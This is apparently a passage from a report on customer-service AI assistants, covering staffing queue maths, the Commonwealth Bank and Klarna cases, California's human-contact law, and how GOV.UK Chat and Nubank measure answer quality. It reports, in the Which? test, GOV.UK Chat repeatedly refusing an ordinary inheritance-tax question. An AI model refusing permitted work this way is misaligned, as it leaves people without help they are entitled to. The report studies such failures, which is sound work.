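*C* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*).

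In this example, *C* is 57%. The mean wait, including customers who don't wait at all, is *C* × *s*/(*N* − *a*), where *s* is the average handling time. This gives 0.57 × 6/2, or about 1.7 minutes. The share of customers who wait longer than a time *t* is *C* × e^(−(*N* − *a*)*t*/*s*). With the same 22 staff, a few more handoffs change the results dramatically:

| Handoffs per hour | Staff time in use | Mean wait | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
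|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | 1.7 minutes | 0.4% |
| 210 | 95% | 4.6 minutes | 6% |
| 215 | 98% | 10.5 minutes | 25% |
| 218 | 99% | 28 minutes | 58% |
| 220 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

A 7.5% increase in handoffs, from 200 to 215, cuts the spare capacity from two workers to half a worker. The formula divides by that spare capacity, so the mean wait becomes six times as long. One more worker would bring the mean wait down to 2.7 minutes.

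The 15 extra handoffs add about 1,925 minutes of waiting per hour, or just over two hours per handoff, mostly for other customers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a rule that treats the cost of each handoff as fixed, but the true cost is much higher when staff are nearly at capacity. A trigger that suits a quiet morning may therefore send too many cases to staff in the busiest hour. At those times, a company could hold back handoffs about minor matters and move reports of stolen cards to the front of the queue.

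Waits become unmanageable when handoffs increase but staffing doesn't. If both double, to 400 handoffs an hour and 44 staff, the mean wait falls to about 39 seconds, because a larger team is less likely to have everyone busy at once.

The formula assumes that customers arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times vary widely, and that nobody gives up. Some customers do give up, which keeps the queue from growing forever. A queue near its limit also takes hours to reach the averages in the table, so a short rush does less harm than the table suggests. But a billing error can send hundreds of customers to staff at once, making waits longer than the formula predicts.

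### Harder conversations for the staff who remain

An assistant usually takes the easy questions, so the conversations left for staff take longer on average. Suppose a company gets 100 conversations per hour. Sixty are easy and take three minutes each, and 40 are hard and take ten. Staff spend 180 minutes on the easy ones and 400 on the hard ones. An assistant that handles all the easy ones removes 60% of the conversations but only 31% of the staff time.

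If the company had 12 staff and cut 60% of them too, about five would remain. The hard conversations alone would keep nearly seven people busy, so the queue would grow all day. The company would need at least seven people to keep up, and more to keep waits short.

Small increases in handling time also lengthen waits. In the example with 200 handoffs and 22 staff, if each conversation takes 27 seconds longer, the mean wait rises from 1.7 minutes to more than 11. With 36 extra seconds per conversation, the staff can't keep up. A manager who watches only the number of handoffs would see no change.

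### When the assistant stops working

A model outage sends the easy questions back to staff all at once. Suppose customers start 2,000 conversations an hour and the assistant normally hands one in ten to staff. If the assistant fails for an hour and every customer joins the queue, 22 staff can help 220 of them at six minutes each, and 1,780 are still waiting when the assistant returns. New handoffs then arrive at 200 an hour again, which leaves staff time for only 20 people an hour from the backlog, so clearing it would take 89 hours.

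Many of the waiting customers would have quick questions, and many would give up. Even if three quarters gave up, staff would need about 22 hours to help the rest. Sending the waiting customers back to the assistant once it works is much faster. If one in ten still needs a person, staff can clear the remaining 178 in about nine hours.

A company can also keep a second model or scripted replies to the most common questions as a backup. Each needs its own review, because a second model may follow the company's rules differently and the scripts may be out of date.

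### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice assistant, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The assistant had gone live in June. It identified what callers needed and passed them to a specialist when appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

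The union said calls were in fact rising. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, managers were offering overtime and had team leaders answering the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal because, it said, the bank refused to be open about call volumes.

In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment had left out relevant business considerations and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It apologised to the workers, who could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment.

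The bank's statement is good evidence that it misjudged how many staff it needed, but not that the voice assistant worked badly. The Finance Sector Union reported in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that management had failed to consider properly that a rise in calls would last for months. The assistant could have reduced calls by 2,000 a week while the total still rose for other reasons. Outsiders would need the call counts to measure its effect.

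Even if the bank's figure was right, it was weak support for cutting 45 jobs. On a 38-hour week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. At six minutes each, the calls would take 200 hours, the work of about five people. Breaks, training, paperwork and any expectation that the assistant would take more calls later would hardly explain a gap that large.

### Klarna's changing account

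Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, made much bigger claims. In February 2024 it announced that its new assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In the same press release, reprinted in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. OpenAI, which supplied the model, published the same claims.

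These are company claims, and the comparison with human agents was probably uneven. If the assistant got easier questions, it could match the agents' overall satisfaction while giving worse service on each kind of question. At Alibaba, where workers were randomly assigned to get the assistant, satisfaction fell and repeat contacts did not clearly change.

The figure of 700 agents also depends on assumptions. It implies about 3,300 conversations per agent per month. At 11 minutes each, these would take about 600 hours, nearly four times a normal working month. The figure therefore makes sense only if an agent could handle almost four chats at once, or if a person would also have finished many of the assistant's conversations unusually quickly.

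In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality", as Finextra reported. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person. Klarna was testing a group of workers who could work from home, and hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

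Klarna continued to use its assistant. Also in 2025, Siemiatkowski said in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop that it handled 1.3 million errands per month, the work of about 800 people. By November he said it was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

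From 2024 to 2025, the monthly count fell by more than 40%, while the number of agents the assistant supposedly equalled rose. One errand may involve several conversations, or the assistant may have taken on harder work. Either way, these figures can't show how much the assistant improved.

In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as the "VIP experience". According to Customer Experience Dive, he repeated that the company had focused too much on cost and said that satisfaction with the agents Klarna now recruits from its own customers was very high. This is again the company's own account. He also expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 as people leave, according to Fortune (2026).

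According to many accounts, Klarna laid off its service staff and then rehired them. Siemiatkowski says that the agents worked for outside firms, which moved them to other work, and that nobody lost their job. Only those firms' records could confirm this. But if the agents were outsourced, we can't tell much from Klarna's falling headcount about how many people answer its customers.

### Counting customers who gave up

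Companies often judge an assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a handoff. This rate is easy to calculate because the log already records every handoff, but it counts a conversation as a success even if the customer gave up.

Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 conversations. It hands 2,000 to staff, who solve them all, and it solves 7,200 of the other 8,000 itself. Its containment rate is 80%, and 92% of customers get help. The company then hides the button for reaching a person behind three menus, and 1,000 of the 2,000 customers who need one give up. The containment rate rises to 90% and staff get half as many handoffs, but the share of customers who get help falls to 82%.

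A long queue can have the same effect. If the company records a handoff only when a customer reaches a person, each customer who gives up waiting improves the assistant's score. The score may then improve on days when service is especially poor, and a manager could use it to justify cutting more staff.

People disagree about whether companies would let this happen. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, wrote for a business coalition that companies have no incentive to make customers wait longer than necessary, because they don't want dissatisfied customers. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, the writer Doctorow (2026) argues that a company that replaces a person with AI usually doesn't care whether the job is done well.

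CalChamber's argument is more convincing for a shoe shop, whose customers can easily buy elsewhere, than for a company that already holds the customer's money. Even a company that wants satisfied customers may harm them by accident if it rewards managers for containment. Doctorow's claim is too broad, since Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both had reasons to reverse course once poor service or overworked staff became a problem. But both companies had already acted on figures that made automation look better, or at least cheaper, than it was.

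A better measure starts with everyone who asks for a person, including those who leave before reaching one. The company should also count customers who return by any route, because someone who gives up on the chat may phone the next day. This count still misses people who give up for good, so a fall in repeat contacts, like the 25% Klarna reported, can mean better answers or more customers giving up. To tell these apart, the company can ask a random sample of customers a few days later whether their problem is solved.

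### What California's law requires

From January 1, 2027, California will give customers of large companies a right to ask for a person, according to a December 2026 Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, according to the enacted text on CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). During regular business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to request a person wherever they offer customer service, including in a chatbot.

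When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once a person answers, the company must also try to keep any further wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. The 15-minute deadline doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

A large company also may not present a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the chatbot for one, the company must clearly disclose that it is not human. An unlabeled chatbot email signed "Sam" could well break this rule.

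Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who waits for an hour cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, and some telecom and water services that already follow state rules. It also excuses companies that cannot comply because of an emergency or an IT outage. It sets no limit on how long that excuse lasts, which could matter if an hour's outage leaves days of backlog.

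### Whether the deadline is reasonable

The office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Zbur (2026), argued that automated systems handle routine requests well but struggle with problems that need judgment, flexibility or empathy. It said people often spend hours in these systems without a solution, and that delays can affect their access to medicine, travel and utilities.

The strongest objection on cost was to an earlier version of the bill, which required a connection within five minutes and capped total hold time at ten. In March 2026, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* argued that companies use chatbots partly to cope with rises and falls in demand, and that a five-minute deadline would force them to hire more staff instead.

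According to the queueing formula, 23 staff handling 215 handoffs per hour at six minutes each can connect about 98% of customers within 15 minutes. Connecting the same share within five minutes takes 25 staff, an increase of 9%. Uneven demand would raise staffing costs further, because the company would need enough staff for its busiest hour.

The appointment option answers much of this objection. If 260 people ask for help in one busy hour and 22 staff can serve 220, the company can book the other 40 for later. When requests fall back to 200 per hour, staff can clear those appointments in two hours. For many companies, the callback may matter more than the 15-minute deadline in the title of PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

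Appointments don't help a company that has too few staff all day. If 230 people ask every hour, ten per hour must wait for an appointment, or 100 over a ten-hour day. Another 100 join them the next day, and staff still have no time for the first group. By the end of a five-day week, 500 people are waiting, and the company can no longer offer everyone a time within one business day.

Enforcement is a weaker point of the law. The Reason Foundation noted that the early version did not require companies to record or report response times, which would make repeated failures hard to prove. The enacted text still does not require this, and it drops the earlier version's mandatory complaint process. CalChamber also asked how the state's attorney general could measure a "good faith effort". Under the enacted text, reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance are enough. This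 protects a company that plans its staffing carefully and has an unusually bad day, but it may also make it hard to penalise one that plans poorly.

A company can prove its compliance more easily if it records when each customer asks for a person, when they reach one, and when they leave. It can also use these records to correct its containment rate. The law won't help customers who don't know they need a person, such as those who believed the device rule that Cursor's AI assistant made up.

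### Other rules on reaching a person

Other proposals differ in whom they cover and when the customer gets a choice. A 2025 California bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covered only food delivery platforms and required a streamlined way to reach a live representative. New York City has proposed a rule against repeated incorrect answers from chatbots, which a company could break even if it met California's deadline every time.

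The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3653* would require businesses to offer a person at the start of an automated call or chat during business hours. Customers would not have to search for a hidden button, but some would choose a person for questions the assistant could have answered. In the example with 2,000 conversations and 200 handoffs per hour, if 2% of the other 1,800 customers chose a person, staff would get 36 more conversations per hour, for a total of 236, which is more than 22 people can handle.

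## GOV.UK Chat: what reading a sample of answers can show

California's law assumes that a company has staff who can take over from its chatbot. When the British government opened its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, to the public in March 2026, the assistant could not yet transfer anyone to a person. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, was still working on handoffs to other departments. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in the trials had wanted an adviser who could see their records. Without handoffs, GDS had to find bad answers in other ways, and one of the main ones was to have experts read and score answers from the log.

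The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the assistant in the GOV.UK app on March 26 but did not announce it until May 14. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

### From question to answer

GOV.UK Chat answers only from the more than 80,000 pages of guidance published on GOV.UK, and links each answer to the pages it used. New York similarly limited its MyCity chatbot to official pages.

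GOV.UK Chat first searches each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one, according to Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record from October 2025. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the later steps. A language model sorts messages into greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, and a filter blocks harmful questions. The system retrieves passages close in meaning to the question, favouring current, authoritative pages. Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, drafts an answer, and a second filter checks it before the user sees it.

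The second filter checks for personal advice, poor language and an unsuitable tone, so a polite answer that leaves out an important exception can pass it. The filters have a better record against deliberate abuse. During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply, and none succeeded.

The "Human review" entry in the official record describes users checking the linked pages themselves. GDS does its own checking in three ways: it runs automated tests against prepared answers, has experts read conversations, and uses software to monitor live answers and flag possible problems for a person.

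### What counted as accurate

GDS ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version, and reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the app, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that government guidance could answer. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which GDS credits to its data scientists and better models.

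An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard that GDS sets for published content, so a reply could fail even if every sentence was true. Many of the failures answered only part of the question. This was partly by design, because the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance when GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete one. Government rules also have many conditions, often on separate pages, and the assistant may retrieve only some of them.

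The 10% is therefore not the share of answers that were false. The assistant also answered only 88% of in-scope questions, so the 90% is not the share of users who got what they needed. If the accuracy score covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

In response to the web pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) had the assistant ask clarifying questions about ambiguous requests, and the 88% already reflects that change. In its roadmap, GDS promises a more conversational version in March 2027 that will guide users to "more complete answers".

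### Errors since the launch

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes guides for taxpayers, asked the assistant a series of common tax questions. According to the group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the assistant gave a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the group asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant said no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may well owe tax.

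The group also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment, a subsidy for heating. The assistant began with a plain "No". The limit is £35,000 of total taxable income, so a pensioner with a few thousand pounds of other taxable income might have to repay. The reply went on to suggest checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed that suggestion.

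Ruby Flanagan, who writes for the consumer organisation Which?, got a mostly sound answer from GOV.UK Chat about rental income, but it left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 tax-free allowance and deducting their actual expenses. When she asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the assistant repeatedly refused to answer.

The most disputed reply concerned tax-free childcare. *The model is not the service* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, cites a report in The Times that someone earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 raise would affect their eligibility. The assistant reportedly said they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Parents lose the benefit when their expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000, so the conclusion may have been right for a raise to exactly that amount. But the reason was wrong, and a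 parent who believed it could accept another raise and lose the benefit.

Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, called the assistant's tax answers misleading. The department responsible disputed this and said the replies were appropriate to his questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

People who test an assistant tend to pick hard questions, so these cases can't be used to estimate its error rate. LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS's 90%, but it used a small set of tax questions, so both results could be correct. If 15% of all questions were about tax and the assistant got 80% of those right, it would need to get about 92% of the others right to score 90% overall.

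The Government Digital Service (GDS) said in May that performance matched the recent pilot, but gave no new figure. In August, its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the assistant experimental and described a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". One answer in ten is a lot to call "small", even if many of those answers are merely incomplete. Which? warns that a taxpayer who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax, may also owe a penalty, and probably can't use the AI's mistake as an excuse, because the app keeps telling people to check.

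### Drawing the sample and writing the criteria

To draw a random sample, software can give every answer in the log a random number and pick the answers with the 500 lowest numbers. The first 500 answers of the day would be easier to collect but may not represent the rest, because people who write in the early morning may ask about different things from people who write at night. The pool should include refusals and blocked drafts, or reviewers will never see a case like Flanagan's inheritance tax question. Reviewers also need the earlier messages in each conversation to judge an answer such as "Yes, you can".

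The criteria should exist before anyone starts reading, since reviewers who invent them along the way will judge the first answers differently from the last. GDS uses six:

- **Groundedness:** the answer follows the retrieved passages.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** it addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
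- **Completeness:** it includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the assistant performs and answers consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** it contains nothing inappropriate that would embarrass the government.

Groundedness and accuracy need separate scores, because an answer can faithfully follow an outdated page like the shoe shop's winter notice.

Reviewers also need something to compare answers with. According to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, experts from the tax authority, HMRC, helped score GOV.UK Chat's answers, and the team compared answers with examples written by content designers.

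A single pass mark gives no idea how much harm a failure could do. Bearing & Course Advisory makes this criticism of the 90%, which could leave the remaining failures in trivial questions or in ones about visas and benefits. Reviewers can add a grade for severity. The replies that LITRG and Which? reported might come out like this:

| Question | Problem with the reply | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Does £5,000 of bank interest require a tax return? | None | None |
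| How can I reduce inheritance tax? | No answer | Low: the user has to look elsewhere |
| How is rental income taxed? | Leaves out the choice between the allowance and expenses | Medium: the landlord may report the wrong profit |
| Must I repay my heating payment? | Gives a firm "No" before the condition | Medium: users with other income may owe money |
| Is there tax on a house given to a sister? | Says no tax arises | High: the bill may be large, and the gift hard to undo |

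Under GDS's definition, the replies about rent and about the gifted house would both simply be inaccurate.

### Two people, one answer

A second person should score some of the same answers without seeing the first person's marks. Suppose two reviewers read the same 500 answers. One marks 40 as wrong, and the other marks 30, including 24 of the same answers. They agree on 478 of the 500, or 95.6%.

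Chance could account for much of the 95.6% agreement, because both reviewers pass most answers. They would agree on about 87% even if they assigned their marks at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most possible beyond chance: (95.6 − 87.0)/(100 − 87.0) = 0.66. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The reviewers should then discuss the 22 answers they disagreed on and rewrite any criterion they understood differently.

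Comparing the two lists also gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. The second reviewer caught 24 of the 40 errors the first reviewer found, or 60%. If the second reviewer caught 60% of all the errors, and their list has 30, there are 50 in total. Together the two found 46, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that every mark was correct and that all errors are equally easy to spot. Both reviewers will probably overlook the same subtle omissions, so the true number of missed errors is likely to be higher.

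Having a second reviewer score every answer doubles the cost of scoring. A company could instead use a second reviewer for one answer in five, and for every answer that the first reviewer or a customer considers a serious failure.

### From a failed answer to its cause

The reviewer next finds out whether the needed passage was missing from the sources, retrieval failed to find it, or the model misread it, as with MyCity's answer about tips. For the gifted house, somebody would check which passages the model received. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant doesn't use HMRC's manuals, so a rule that appears only there would be missing from its sources. If the general guidance covers gifts to relatives, the fault lies in retrieval or the model.

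In 2023 the Government Digital Service (GDS) invited 1,000 people to try a prototype, and experts judged a sample of the answers for accuracy and completeness. Some questions failed because the relevant page was too long for the system to handle, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024). Most of the few invented answers followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions. GDS now splits pages into sections that keep their headings, and the assistant asks users to clarify ambiguous questions.

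GDS doesn't write fixes for single questions because the assistant covers too many topics. This is sensible for most failures, since a patch for a question with the phrase "a house to my sister" wouldn't fix the answer to one with "a flat to my son". But a dangerous answer may need a preset reply the same afternoon, while engineers look for the general fix.

GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, which leaves plenty of time to search the log for other users who got the same wrong answer.

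### How precise the score is

GDS has not tied its 90% score to the 1,338 answers from the app pilot, but the two numbers make a good example. If the 1,338 were a random sample and 90% were accurate, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,338) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. If someone drew many samples of this size, about 95% of them would give a score within 1.6 points of the true one.

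The margin of error depends on how many answers people read, and hardly at all on how many the assistant gives. A sample of 1,084 has a margin of 1.8 points whether it comes from 23,838 answers or 23 million. An assistant can therefore give ten times as many answers without adding any work for the people who measure its average accuracy. But halving the margin from 1.6 points to 0.8 means reading four times as many answers, or 5,352. At three minutes each, that takes about 268 hours instead of 67.

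A change in score between two periods has a wider margin of error than the score for either period. If the score falls from 90% to 88% between two samples of 1,338 answers, the margin on the difference is about 2.4 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Scores for single topics are also less certain. If 200 of the 1,338 answers concerned tax, a 90% score for tax would have a margin of about 4 points.

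The formula covers only the error that comes from chance in choosing the sample, not reviewers' mistakes, which a larger sample won't reduce. If reviewers overlook one wrong answer in five and never mark a right one wrong, a measured accuracy of 90% means a true accuracy of 87.5%. Errors may also cluster among answers given to the same person, and the 2,670 questions in the app pilot came from only 641 people.

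Those people had agreed to test an unreleased app, and the public may ask different questions. A pilot score can therefore turn out too high, so a company needs to keep sampling after launch. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, describes an AI tool that summarises asylum cases for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Error rates in samples of the tool's live work were higher than in the pilot. The group also objects that experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The percentage alone is a poor measure of the checking, because 0.3% of a million summaries would be 3,000, which is plenty for estimating an average, while 0.3% of 20,000 would be only 60.

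### Faults too rare to see

A sample large enough to measure average accuracy can easily miss a rare and dangerous fault. GDS hasn't published how serious its failures were, but suppose reviewers found no serious failures in 1,338 random answers. If the true rate of serious failures is *r*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *r*)^1,338, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.224%. The reviewers could be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.224%, but they couldn't rule out a rate just under it. Dividing 3 by the number of answers read gives nearly the same limit.

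That limit would allow about 34 serious failures among the assistant's first 15,000 questions. British government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to LITRG. If GOV.UK Chat gave 100,000 answers a day, about 224 of them would be serious failures at the same rate.

The same shortcut applied to the 508 failed attempts to trick the assistant gives a limit of 0.6%. But the shortcut is much less reliable here, because the attempts weren't a random sample of future ones. An attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again and tell others.

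A fault can be rarer still. If one answer in 10,000 contains it, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers includes at least one example is 1 − 0.9999^*n*:

| Answers read | Chance of seeing the fault | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 hours |
| 1,338 | 13% | 67 hours |
| 5,000 | 39% | 250 hours |
| 10,000 | 63% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1,500 hours |

The real chances are somewhat lower, because the reviewer must also recognise the fault. A team that reads 500 answers a day will have read 30,000 after 60 days, but if the assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, the fault will have appeared about 600 times by then. Still, one example is often enough to find the rest, because somebody can search the log for similar questions.

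### Which answers to read

A company can improve its chances of finding a harmful fault by using a risk-weighted sample, in which reviewers read more of the answers that could do the most harm. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 5,000 tell people whether they qualify for a benefit, and a fault affects ten of those 5,000. A random sample of 500 from all the answers has a 5% chance of including at least one of the ten. If reviewers instead read 400 of the benefit answers and 100 of the others, the chance rises to 57%.

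The raw error rate from such a sample is misleading. If 60 of the 400 benefit answers and 5 of the 100 other answers are wrong, the error rate for the sample is 13%. But benefit answers make up only 5% of all answers, so their 15% error rate should get a weight of 5%, and the 5% error rate for other answers should get a weight of 95%. The corrected estimate is 5.5%.

A complaint-led sample consists of answers that customers reported. It costs little, and it is good at finding needless refusals, which people notice at once. It can also reveal problems that no reviewer had thought of. But Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users believed the answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and some believed they would spot any inaccuracy. Neither group is likely to report the reply about the gifted house. Even after GDS improved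 its warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. Complaints can also rise after a critical newspaper article even if the answers are no worse.

A company with time to review 500 answers a day might read 200 chosen at random, 200 on high-risk topics and 100 that customers or software had flagged. After five days, the random sample would contain 1,000 answers, enough to estimate average accuracy to within about 2 percentage points.

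The random part is worth keeping even though most of its answers will be fine, because the other samples depend on a guess about where the errors are, whether the guess comes from a manager's list of risky topics, a customer's suspicion or a model grader's score. If the ten faulty answers in the example were about something nobody considered risky, the sample with 400 benefit answers would have only a 1% chance of including one, compared with 5% for the purely random sample. When a serious error turns up in the random part, the company should add its topic to the high-risk list.

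## Nubank's support assistants: letting a model grade the answers people cannot read

Staff who read 500 answers a day leave most of a large company's conversations unread. A model can grade the rest cheaply, but somebody has to check how often its grades are right. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank that has 142.6 million customers according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Nubank vê lucro crescer para R$ 1,1 bilhão* (2026). Gupta and colleagues describe five of the bank's support assistants and the graders that helped Nubank decide which versions to release.

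### How Nubank builds a grader

One assistant answers the question "Where is my card?" It can look up the customer's details, track the delivery and order a replacement. Nubank built five graders for it, each of which passes or fails a conversation on a single point, such as whether the assistant collected a complete address.

Three analysts who knew the bank's procedures each labelled every example and wrote down their reasons, and the majority decided the label. If each analyst gets 10% of the examples wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on 2.8%.

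The grader was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which started with short handwritten instructions. Over about 500 rounds, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, proposed better wording based on the grader's mistakes and the analysts' reasons. Nubank used 70% of the labelled examples for this tuning and kept 30% to test the result.

The instructions for the address check grew from about 12 lines to about 80. With the short version, the grader had marked the assistant as failing in conversations where the customer didn't need a new card or had confirmed the address on file. With the long version, the grader first establishes whether the customer needs a replacement, whether the bank will post a physical card, and whether it will go to the same address. The grader only then checks whether the assistant asked for all the details.

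### From 1% of traffic to everyone

Nubank dropped versions that the graders scored badly. It launched each remaining version on 1% of traffic and then expanded it. A new model also counts as a new version. When the bank switched the card assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model replied without looking up the customer's data until the team added a rule requiring the lookup.

A small launch limits the damage from a bad version. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and a new version gives bad answers in 5% of them instead of 2%. Using it for every conversation would cause 3,000 extra bad answers a day, compared with 30 if it handled only 1% of conversations.

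The drawback of a small launch is that evidence comes in slowly. Nubank measures satisfaction with a net promoter score, which is based on asking customers right after a support contact how likely they are to recommend the service. Companies usually calculate the score by subtracting the percentage of customers who answer 0 to 6 out of 10 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. If 8% of the launch's 1,000 daily customers leave a rating, the company gets 80 ratings a day. If half of those are 9 or 10 and 30% are 6 or below, the score has a margin of error of about 19 points after one day and 3.5 points after 30 days. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would appear about once every ten days, so a company may expand the launch before discovering the fault.

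Nubank compared its new assistants with earlier versions in randomised tests. All the results are in percentage points:

| Assistant | Change in satisfaction score | Satisfaction compared with human staff | Change in share solved without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
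| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |

Four of the five assistants also solved more problems without staff, so most of these satisfaction gains can't have come from sending difficult customers to staff. Nubank attributes the drop for product explanations to temporary failures in requests to the model.

However, the gains don't all come from better grading. The original card assistant could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track and replace cards. This would please customers even if nobody had built a grader, though Nubank says it learned from the graders which changes to make.

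Human staff might also lead the assistants by more if both handled the same questions. Staff receive the conversations that an assistant couldn't finish, and these customers are probably harder to please.

Comparing versions of the card assistant gives better evidence for the graders. The two versions that improved most, with failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the original's, also had the largest satisfaction gains, about 37 points. A version whose failure rate hardly improved had almost no gain in satisfaction. The graders were evidently measuring something that mattered to customers. But the relationship differs between assistants. In debt management, the failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. Nubank also never launched the versions its graders rejected, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of them.

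### How often the graders were right

Gupta and colleagues report accuracy for four of the five graders. The table also includes the score a grader would get by always giving the more common verdict.

| Grader | Labelled examples | Always the common verdict | Short instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: failures in replacing a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| E2: collecting the address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
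| E3: checking the delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| E4: keeping replies concise | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Tuning improved every grader, but E3 was still wrong on more than a quarter of its test examples. With the short instructions, E2 did worse than a rule that does not use the conversation.

The 88.9% for E2 is the least certain result, though it looks the best. Thirty percent of 90 examples is 27, and the scores match 24 of 27 correct for the tuned grader (88.89%) and 21 of 27 for the common-verdict rule (77.78%). The grader therefore probably got just three more examples right than the rule did. A 95% confidence interval for the grader's true accuracy runs from about 71% to 98%.

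The paper's interval for E2 is plus or minus 0.00 points because it covers only the variation between five runs on the same examples. A grader that makes the same three mistakes in every run gets an interval of zero. For E3, which had about 245 test examples, the paper's interval is plus or minus 0.76 points, while the uncertainty from so few examples is about 5.6 points.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. About six of E2's 27 test examples had the less common label. If that label was "fail", three mistakes could mean the grader missed half the failures or none. Gupta and colleagues write that a few hundred labels are enough to build an effective grader. That many may be enough to write good instructions, but 27 test examples are too few to distinguish an excellent grader from a mediocre one.

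### Why agreement between graders is weak evidence

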